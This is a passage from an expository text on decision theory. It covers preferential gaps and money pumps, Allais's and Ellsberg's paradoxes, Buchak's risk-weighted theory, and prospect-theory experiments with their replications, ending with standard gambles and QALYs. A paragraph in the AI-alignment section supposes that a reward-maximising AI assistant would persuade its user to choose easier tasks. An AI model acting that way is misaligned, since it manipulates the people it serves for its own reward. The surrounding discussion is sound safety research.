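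Gaps can also affect how people compare lotteries. Suppose the nurse from the earlier sections prefers staying if the chance of a good move is below 65 percent and prefers going if it is above 85 percent, but has no preference in between. Then no single percentage measures the utility of staying. Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms other than completeness, some utility function still gives a higher expected utility to any lottery she prefers to another, and equal expected utilities to lotteries between which she is indifferent.

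But we can't recover the nurse's preferences from this function. If a good move has a utility of 1 and a bad move 0, we could give staying a utility of 0.7 or 0.8, and either would be consistent with all her preferences. If the move has a 75 percent chance of going well, its expected utility is higher than that of staying at 0.7 but lower at 0.8, yet she prefers neither option. To describe her preferences fully, we need the whole set of utility functions consistent with them, and we should say she prefers one option only when it has the higher expected utility under every function in the set.

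### Whether gaps lead to a sure loss

The simplest money pump for preferential gaps has two steps. The student has a training place as a doctor. Someone offers to exchange it for a place as a cellist, and then to exchange that for a place as a doctor with £500 less pay. The pay cut doesn't give her a preference between the two careers, just as the raise didn't, so neither exchange goes against her preferences. If she accepts both, she ends up with a worse version of what she had. However, her preferences don't compel her to accept either.

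The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy that prevents the loss. A person who follows it never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. The student may still exchange medicine for music, but she will not then go back to medicine for less pay.

Thornley shows that this policy never makes a person act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she looks ahead. The policy could do so only if she had already turned down A, the policy forbade B because she likes it less than A, and the only alternative was C, which she likes even less than B. But since her strict preferences are transitive, she also likes C less than A, so she would have looked ahead and chosen A.

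Thornley argues against a common claim in AI safety, that theorems show advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility or else accept sure losses. He finds that none of the theorems people cite shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive utilities from axioms and are not about losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

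Gustafsson gives a more elaborate money pump for preferences with gaps, in which the student cannot avoid the loss by luck. The student has her place as a doctor and knows she will get the following offers.

1. She can pay £100 to keep her place and end the negotiation.
2. If she refuses, she can pay £200 to keep her place and end the negotiation.
3. If she refuses again, she can become a cellist for free.
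4. If she refuses that too, she must either keep her place as a doctor for free or pay £100 to become a cellist.

At step 4, she might choose either option. If she refuses at step 3, she might therefore become a cellist £100 poorer, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to becoming a cellist for free. Gustafsson argues that a rational person avoids such a risk, so she would accept at step 3. At step 2, she then chooses between paying £200 to remain a doctor and becoming a cellist, and she might do either. So if she refuses at step 1, she might pay £200, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to paying £100. She therefore pays £100 at step 1 to keep a place she could have kept for free.

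But this risk comes entirely from her own later choices. If she follows Thornley's policy, she knows that once she has refused to become a cellist for free, she will not pay £100 to become one. She can safely refuse every offer and remain a doctor at no cost. Gustafsson discusses a similar defence and replies that by step 4 the free place as a cellist is gone, so it is hard to see why paying for a place would be irrational. He therefore thinks she should be cautious even if she is certain of what she will do.

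This is difficult to accept. Even if breaking the policy wouldn't be irrational, the student only needs to know that she will keep to it. Since the policy never conflicts with her preferences, she has no temptation to break it. The money-pump argument for completeness is therefore weak.

One could object that the policy makes her behave as if she had no gap. Once she has exchanged medicine for music, she refuses to go back for less pay, just as someone who ranked the two equally would. A utility function may well fit everything she does. But it would depend on the order of the offers and on her arbitrary choices, so we could not learn from it what she valued beforehand.

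### Allais's gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence. In a version with dollar prizes, someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and four gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
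| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because both will probably pay nothing and gamble 4 has a much larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0),

and if we subtract 0.89u($1m) from both sides, we get

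0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and if we subtract 0.89u($0) from both sides, we get

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction arises whatever utilities we give to the prizes, so a concave utility curve can't explain the choices.

Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he made these choices himself when he first saw a similar pair of problems. He then arranged the prizes by ticket, as in the table above. On tickets 12 to 100, the two gambles in each pair pay the same, so the choice between them matters only on tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage decided he would rather have the certain prize on those eleven tickets, so he switched to gamble 3 and concluded that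 he had corrected an error.

Someone who still prefers gambles 1 and 4 can answer that she cares about being guaranteed a prize, which no single column of Savage's table shows. Gamble 1 guarantees a prize only because tickets 12 to 100 win as well as tickets 1 to 11.

The philosopher Lara Buchak develops this answer into a theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. To value a gamble, we order its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person gets at least, and then add each possible improvement on it:

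u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, and so on. The function r determines how much an uncertain improvement counts. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half counts for only a quarter of its size.

Suppose r(p) = p², and that $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. In gamble 2, the person has a 99 percent chance of getting at least $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Its value is 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

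| | Expected utility | Buchak's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

With these utilities, expected utility favours gambles 2 and 4, while Buchak's formula favours gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. The function r expresses how much a person is willing to sacrifice in the worst case for a chance of something better, not a mistake about the probabilities. Buchak's theory separates a person's attitude to risk from her utilities for outcomes, whereas the vNM numbers combine the two in a single curve.

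### The price of breaking independence

Gustafsson argues that people who violate independence can also face a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds the one-in-three chance as a two-stage gamble. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss, which pays $3 million if it lands heads. If she reaches the toss, she may swap it for a certain $1 million.

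She knows she would swap. Swapping would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less. So she pays a small fee at the start to remove the option of swapping, although she could have kept her original chance for free by declining to swap.

People who make Allais's choices are vulnerable to a longer sequence of offers. Suppose a fair coin decides whether such a person gets gamble 2 or gamble 3. After the toss, she may pay $200 to exchange gamble 2 for gamble 1, or gamble 3 for gamble 4. She prefers the new gamble in each case, and we can assume she prefers it enough to pay.

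Judged before the toss, however, these exchanges do not improve her odds. A coin toss between gambles 2 and 3 gives her a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, and so does a coin toss between gambles 1 and 4. She foresees that she will waste $200, so she pays $100 at the start to cancel the exchanges. She then has the coin toss between gambles 2 and 3, which she could have kept for free by declining to exchange.

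The argument assumes that she looks ahead, that at each stage she considers only what is still possible, and that she would rather have the same odds without paying for them. Buchak accepts a principle that implies the last of these. The argument does not assume completeness. Thornley is right that Gustafsson needs completeness to defend the independence axiom in full, but Allais's choices violate a weaker principle, which Gustafsson defends without assuming completeness.

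A policy like Thornley's wouldn't help either, because it would have to make her refuse an exchange that she wants after the toss. Buchak replies to arguments of this kind that a person who knows she will not refuse later doesn't really have the free option, so paying at the start is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences because they make the free option unavailable to her.

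The dispute is therefore about whether preferences are defective if a person would pay to stop themselves from acting on them later. If they are, Gustafsson's argument against Allais's choices succeeds. It will not convince someone who thinks a person may reasonably judge a gamble differently once part of the uncertainty is resolved.

### Counting regret as part of the outcome

We could instead try to reconcile Allais's choices with expected utility by counting regret as part of the outcome, as we did with the disappointment of the nurse's colleague. Someone who chooses gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that she gave up a certain million, whereas someone who gets nothing from gamble 4 would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing with regret" has a low enough utility compared with "nothing", the choices no longer contradict expected utility.

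The regret may have to be very strong, though. Suppose that winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that regret lowers the utility of winning nothing in gamble 2 by R. The expected utility of gamble 2 is then 1.09 − 0.01R, which is below 1 only if R is more than 9, or nine times the difference in utility between winning $1 million and winning nothing without regret. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, R only has to be more than 1.

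The cause of the regret also matters. Suppose she regrets her choice whenever she learns that her ticket would have won a million in the other gamble. If she sees her ticket number, she will feel the same regret when she draws ticket 1 in gamble 4, because that ticket would have won a million in gamble 3. The same loss then appears on the same ticket in both pairs, so the contradiction remains. Regret resolves the contradiction only if giving up a certainty hurts more than giving up a small chance, or if she doesn't find out which ticket she drew in gamble 4. We could test both explanations by asking people how they feel or by changing what they learn after the draw.

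Without tests like these, anyone could use the same method to excuse any choice. The man with the three university posts could say he objects to being "a full professor who paid for a post he could have kept". Gustafsson therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person need not be indifferent between them. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing a child. Gustafsson accepts that getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. But he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped.

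This rule prevents the axioms from becoming empty, but it means that we can no longer use them to judge preferences by structure alone, because someone first has to decide which concerns are reasonable. Regret seems reasonable to include, since the person has to live through the unpleasant feeling. But if outcomes include regret, the axioms require her to rank "nothing, after giving up a certain million" against every other outcome, such as winning ten dollars. Nobody could offer her a choice between just those two, because she can give up a certain million only if it is also on offer.

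### Doing without continuity

Gustafsson finds no true money pump for continuity. His example of someone who violates it is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. He comes closest to a pump with the opposite attitude, that of a person who would give up something she values for any chance of a great prize, however tiny. She pays a fixed amount for a prospect that can be as close as we like to the one she already had. That looks foolish, but it isn't a true money pump because she gets something in return.

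Giving up continuity also weakens the theory less than giving up completeness or independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms, we can assign each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we average each number in the list over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and prefer the lottery with the higher average at the first place where the averages differ. For the candy eater, the first number could represent survival and the second candy, so that candy matters only when the risks of death are exactly equal. The paper suggests the same structure for AI systems that must put safety before everything else.

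### A standard for people and machines

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses Thornley's argument to reject expected utility as a standard for both people and AI systems, though Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that his policy and Petersen's formal version of it cast doubt on decision-tree separability, because someone who follows the policy takes account of options she no longer has.

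They propose that preferences need only be *coherently extendible*, which means that one can fill any gaps without breaking the other axioms. The student meets this standard, since she could rank the two careers in either order. The man with the three posts does not, because he would have to give up a preference he already has. People who make Allais's choices fail for the same reason. So even if the argument about gaps succeeds, it doesn't support cyclic preferences or Buchak's theory.

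Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise two practical objections. First, they cite a result by Camara that for many utility functions, no efficient procedure can compute choices that satisfy the axioms. This is a good reason to expect both people and machines to fall short, but a standard may be correct even if nobody can fully meet it. Second, they object that the theory rules out too little, because even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. We therefore can't predict what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know something about its utilities.

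Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it safer. An AI assistant that tries to maximise its total reward across tasks has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easier ones. They would instead give the assistant complete preferences about how to carry out any particular series of tasks, but leave gaps in its preferences between one series and another. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no reason to influence which tasks the user chose. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems, and they do not claim that systems with complete preferences must be unsafe.

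Gaps could also help an AI system represent its user faithfully. An adviser that assigned a utility to each of the student's careers would usually rank one above the other, and might steer her towards it even though she has no preference between them.

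## What laboratory choices between gambles show

Savage treated his answer to Allais's gambles as a mistake and corrected it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought such answers followed a pattern that a better theory could predict. Their paper *Prospect Theory* (1979) reports how students and university staff chose between imaginary gambles, mostly for Israeli pounds. A typical Israeli family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

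### Two pairs of choices

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain: 82% chose it | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing: 18% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400: 17% | 33% chance of 2,500: 83% |
| 3 | 3,000 for certain: 80% | 80% chance of 4,000: 20% |
| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000: 35% | 20% chance of 4,000: 65% |

Choices 1 and 2 form a *common-consequence* pair, like Allais's. Both options in choice 1 include a 66 percent chance of 2,400, which choice 2 replaces with a 66 percent chance of nothing. Choices 3 and 4 form a *common-ratio* pair, because choice 4 divides both chances of winning in choice 3 by four. The independence axiom requires a person to pick the safer option in both choices of a pair or in neither. The first pair had 72 respondents and the second had 95. Most people switched. In the first pair, 61 percent took the safer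 option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2.

These samples were small, so Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Their paper, *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, compares 13 pairs of questions and finds the original pattern in 12. The common-consequence and common-ratio patterns appeared in every country, but most effects were smaller than in 1979. In choice 4, where 65 percent had originally taken the larger prize, the new participants split 51 to 49.

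Expected utility could account for about 44 percent of the answers to these pairs, and prospect theory for 91 percent. The comparison favors prospect theory because any answer that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky also chose the questions to expose failures of expected utility. The replication shows that people reliably break the axioms on these questions, but not how often they would break them on gambles picked at random.

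### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what they have now, and that they do not take probabilities at face value. In the value function that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. They fitted this function to the answers of 25 graduate students with the formulas

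v(x) = xᵃ for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −λxᵃ for a loss of x,

where the median student had a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The value of each gain is then multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability p:

w(p) = pᵍ / (pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ)^(1/g).

For gains, g was 0.61. The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Economists call this *probability weighting*. A 5 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.13, and an 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.61.

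In choices 3 and 4, the formulas give a gain of 3,000 a value of 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148, and a gain of 4,000 a value of about 1,478.

| | Weight × value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 × 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 × 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 × 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 × 1,478 | 386 |

The certain sum has the higher value in the first comparison and the larger prize has the higher value in the second, as in the experiment. Lowering the probability from 100 to 80 percent reduces its weight by 39 percent, while lowering it from 25 to 20 percent reduces its weight by only 10 percent. If probabilities were unweighted, both reductions would be 20 percent.

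Probability weighting also explains why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman's median participant valued a 5 percent chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95 percent chance at only $78. Attitudes to risk reversed for losses, where the participant would pay $8 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $100 but only $84 to avoid a 95 percent chance.

This affects any method that infers a value from a stated probability. The nurse was indifferent between staying and a 75 percent chance of a good move, so we gave staying a utility of 0.75. If she weights probabilities like the median student, 75 percent has a weight of 0.57, and we should have given staying a utility of 0.57.

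A further difficulty is that choices depend on the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. In one 1979 question, people imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then chose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. In another, a different group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both questions, people were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. But 84 percent took the certain amount in the first question and only 31 percent in the second.

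*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of a similar problem with dollars, found a smaller shift, with 84 percent choosing the safe option for gains and 56 percent for losses. A person who received 2,000 pounds a minute ago and gave back 500 will soon be in the same position as one who received 1,500. A defender of expected utility could count the bad feeling of losing 500 pounds as part of the outcome, but if that feeling fades within the hour, it is a poor guide to which future the person would rather have.

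### Betting on unknown odds

These experiments gave people the probabilities. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked how people choose when they don't know them. Suppose you draw one ball from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Would you rather win $100 if the ball is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

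Most people bet on red in the first question and on black or yellow in the second, choosing the bet with known odds each time (one in three, then two in three). No assignment of probabilities to the colours can explain both choices. The first requires red to be more likely than black. The second requires black or yellow to be more likely than red or yellow, so black must be more likely than red. Within each question, a yellow ball pays the same on either bet, so people who choose this way violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, but controlled experiments later found the same pattern. He counted Savage among those who violated the principle and still wanted to after reflection.

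Some participants may suspect that the experimenter has filled the urn to cheat them. Some experiments remove that worry by letting participants choose which colour wins, and many people still prefer the known odds. They are *ambiguity averse*: they dislike not knowing a probability, apart from any dislike of risk. The nurse has no percentages for whether the ward will be friendly, so if she is ambiguity averse, we may not be able to infer from her bets a single probability that she assigns to a friendly ward.

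### Choosing and pricing

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that a person's ranking of two gambles could depend on how the researchers asked for it. They used pairs such as the following.

- The safer bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that participants had been careless because little was at stake. When they paid people according to their answers, these *preference reversals* became somewhat more common.

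Reversals look like a violation of transitivity, since the person seems to prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from intransitive choices. Most arose because people priced the long shot above a sum they would choose over it. When people have to answer in dollars, the long shot's $16 prize seems to raise the price they name.

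*Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that when people rank several gambles at once, their rankings differ systematically from their choices between two options. It suggests that much of the common-ratio effect may come from presenting gambles in pairs. Expected utility did not fit the rankings either. So we can't find the true ranking by changing the question unless we have some reason to trust one kind of answer more than the others.

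### Ten thousand gambles

With so few questions, a theorist could design a formula to fit each anomaly. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021) by collecting online participants' choices on nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles. They then trained neural networks to predict the share of participants who would choose each gamble.

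The researchers restricted each network to a different family of theories. One could learn any utility curve but had to weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, as in expected utility theory. Another could also learn any weighting curve, as in prospect theory. A third could let the value of a gamble depend on the alternative. The second network predicted choices better than the first, and its curves looked much like those Tversky and Kahneman had drawn. With enough data, however, the networks that evaluated both gambles together predicted choices better still. If the value people place on a gamble depends partly on the alternative, a model that assigns each gamble a single number cannot reproduce all their choices.

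In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues questioned how far these findings generalise. Some of Peterson's pairs contained an option that was worse in every respect, and the online participants chose it surprisingly often. When Thomas and colleagues added random errors to the predictions of a network trained on a laboratory study, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. The original networks therefore probably learned, in part, how inattentive people answer online. Using a large sample of gambles prevents a theorist from selecting convenient questions, but it doesn't show which answers people would stand by.

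### People who would rather not choose

All these experiments forced participants to choose, so a person with no preference between two options would appear in the data to have one. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) instead let participants leave each decision to a coin toss. Their participants compared a bet on an urn of unknown composition with a series of bets whose known odds rose step by step.

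A person with a complete ranking should be indifferent at no more than one step, because better odds make the known bet strictly better. Many participants used the coin at several steps in a row, as we would expect if they had a preferential gap like the student's between medicine and music, where slightly improving one option doesn't make it preferred. But some may have used the coin to hedge against the unknown odds, so the experiment doesn't prove that participants lack a complete ranking.

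In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles. They estimated each person's preferences from the comparisons she did make and used the estimate to decide her payment, so she had a reason to answer truthfully. About 40 percent said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though they said so rarely. People said this about as often when they knew the odds as when they didn't, so the difficulty seems to come more from their preferences than from their beliefs. People were less consistent when Nielsen and Rigotti forced them to choose, so some apparent violations of other axioms may be arbitrary answers from people who had no preference.

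### Letting people correct themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran the kind of experiment that Savage's correction suggests for their paper *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They defined a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would stop violating it once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. They presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, as simple rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay.

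About 85 percent of participants wanted each rule to choose for them, and for independence the figure was 83 percent. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10 percent accepted these. Participants then chose between gambles that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

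Finally, participants saw each conflict on screen and could change their gambles, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Changed gambles to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

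In the remaining cases, people made some other combination of changes. Across all six axioms, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 13 percent. This supports Savage, but much more strongly for some axioms than others. People who broke transitivity usually thought they had made a mistake, though there were only 41 such conflicts.

The results for independence, from 500 online participants, are hard to reconcile with Savage's view. People who had endorsed independence revised their gambles to fit it no more often than people who had endorsed the opposite rule revised theirs to fit that rule. They may have found both rules confusing. But participants who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning gave up independence about as often as they obeyed it (30 percent versus 27 percent). If people violated independence only because they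 were confused, we would expect careful reasoners to side with it more.

How researchers present the axiom may also influence the answer. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), note that such experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed an abstract rule before they saw any gamble it applied to. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed students arguments for and against the sure-thing principle alongside Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, and most of those who had violated the principle kept their choices.

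### Noise that looks like a preference

People often choose differently when asked the same question twice, even a few minutes apart. Random errors of this kind could produce the common-ratio pattern in people who maximise expected utility. Suppose the certain sum has a slightly higher expected utility than the gamble, and that errors follow a bell curve and lead 20 percent of people to choose the gamble instead. If we divide both chances of winning by four, we also divide the difference in expected utility by four. The errors stay the same size, so they reverse more choices. Only 58 percent of people now choose the safer option, down from 80 percent, although nobody's preference has changed.

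McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. Participants stated what certain sum was as good as an 80 percent chance of $40, and what prize, at a 25 percent chance, was as good as a 20 percent chance of $40. Under expected utility, both answers should be the sum whose utility is 0.8 times that of $40. The answers of 900 online participants showed no systematic difference in the direction of the common-ratio effect. The researchers concluded that noise could produce the effect in choices even among people without the underlying preference.

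Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, think the valuation method has its own bias. Errors in comparing utilities become errors in dollars, and if the utility curve bends, the upward and downward errors don't cancel out, so the average valuation depends on the amount of noise. In the simplest model of noise, though, this bias would make risk-averse people appear to show the common-ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. Another possible explanation, from the earlier work on preference reversals, is that people may price gambles differently from how they choose between them.

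Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only when the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. Symmetric errors can't explain such a switch, because they can pull the share of people choosing an option towards one half but not past it. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41 percent pass this test and 7 percent show a majority switching the other way. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, which cover a wider range of gambles, each kind of switch appears in 10 percent of cases. The original 1979 pair passes, with 80 percent choosing the safer option in the first choice and 35 percent in the second. In Ruggeri's replication, the share in the second choice is too close to one half to count.

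Even this test can mislead us when applied to a group. Suppose 60 percent of people slightly prefer the certain sum and each pick it nine times in ten, while the other 40 percent strongly prefer the gamble and never pick the certain sum. Then 54 percent of choices favour the certain sum. After we divide the odds by four, the first group chooses almost at random while the second still usually picks the riskier option, so only about 40 percent of choices favour the safer one. The majority has switched although everyone maximises expected utility apart from random errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that a wide range of results is possible if we allow any pattern of noise, but point out that a test which allows for every pattern will rarely detect a real effect. Asking each person the same questions many times would separate the explanations better than asking more people once.

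The effect also seems to depend on which gambles researchers use. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues varied the prizes and probabilities widely in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, could explain. It is therefore safer to conclude that people's choices violate independence for some prizes and probabilities than that they follow Tversky and Kahneman's curve for all of them.

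### The same answers without any risk

A person might also undervalue a 90 percent chance of $25 because its value is hard to work out. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. For each lottery, he created a "mirror" that looked similar but paid a guaranteed amount. For a 10 percent chance of $25, the mirror paid 10 percent of $25, or $2.50. Because a mirror has a correct value, anyone who states a different one has made an error, whatever their attitude to risk.

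Participants overvalued mirrors with small percentages and undervalued mirrors with large ones, often by as much as they did with lotteries. Those who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. The pattern could arise if participants were unsure of the answer and guessed nearer the middle of the range. Such guesses raise low values and lower high ones, which looks like probability weighting even when there are no probabilities.

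Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. The similarity came from the three quarters of participants who had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants also often valued a plainly worse option more highly, at five to ten times the rate in previous studies. Among the remaining quarter, the typical participant valued the mirrors correctly but still treated lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

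Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this result depends on using the median. The same participants' average valuation of mirrors still shows the pattern, and he considers the median a poor summary of such varied answers. Both descriptions can be true if most of these people valued mirrors correctly and a minority were far off in the predicted direction. In that case, someone who understands the task can value a mirror correctly and still dislike risk, but even a group selected for understanding contains people whose apparent attitudes to risk may be errors.

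Oprea claims only that valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal attitudes to risk reliably, not that such attitudes don't exist. Even the claim about valuations goes further than the mirrors can establish, because two tasks can produce similar answers for different reasons, and a lottery has no correct price against which to count errors. But the mirrors do show that we cannot treat a probability-weighting curve as a record of what people want without first checking that they understood the question.

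### From a few dollars to a life

Nielsen and Rehbeck's largest prize was $30. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that we cannot use choices over such small stakes to draw a utility curve for large stakes. Suppose a woman with a concave utility curve would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she was. Losing $10 must then matter more to her than winning $11, so an extra dollar is worth less than 10/11 as much to her at the top of that $21 range as at the bottom. The same holds for each further $21, so by the time she is $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth only about 1 percent as much. Rabin calculated that she would have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large.

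Hardly anyone is that cautious, so her refusal of the small bet must come from something other than the curvature of her utility for wealth, such as a dislike of losses. If we used her answers to small gambles to predict which career risks she would accept, we would predict that she would be absurdly cautious.

People's choices between imaginary gambles can differ from their choices when large sums of real money are at stake. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) gave people the same menu of gambles at different scales, with some prizes reaching several hundred dollars. When the money was real, people became clearly more risk averse as the prizes grew, but they did not when the large prizes were imaginary. No experiment can offer whole lives as real prizes, so a survey that asks people to gamble with imagined futures has to rely on hypothetical answers, which did not match real behaviour in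 this experiment.

Laboratory gambles are also easier than the nurse's decision because they usually come with stated odds, and the participant already knows what it is like to have ten more dollars. If a person's ranking of two simple bets can depend on whether we ask her to choose between them or to price each one, we have no reason to expect steadier answers when she compares two lives, one of which she has never lived.

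## Health surveys and wage data on risks to life

Governments have to decide how much to spend on making lives longer or healthier. To measure these benefits, health economists ask people to imagine gambling with their own health, and labour economists look at the extra pay people accept for dangerous work.

### The standard gamble

Suppose a man has chronic back pain and expects to live with it for ten more years. In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks him to imagine a treatment that will either give him ten years in full health or kill him immediately. She changes the odds until he has no preference between taking the treatment and living with the pain.

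1. With a 99 percent chance of full health and a 1 percent chance of death, he would take the treatment.
2. With a 70 percent chance of full health, he would refuse it.
3. With a 90 percent chance, he would take it.
4. With an 85 percent chance, he doesn't mind either way.

If death has a value of 0 and full health a value of 1, the pain has a value of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. We used the same method to find the nurse's utility for staying, with a bad move and a good move in place of death and full health.

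Health economists then multiply this value by time. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year in full health or anything equally valuable, so ten years in pain count as 8.5 QALYs. A cure would gain the man 1.5 QALYs. A drug that left him in pain but let him live two years longer would gain him 1.7, so on this measure it would be slightly better than the cure.

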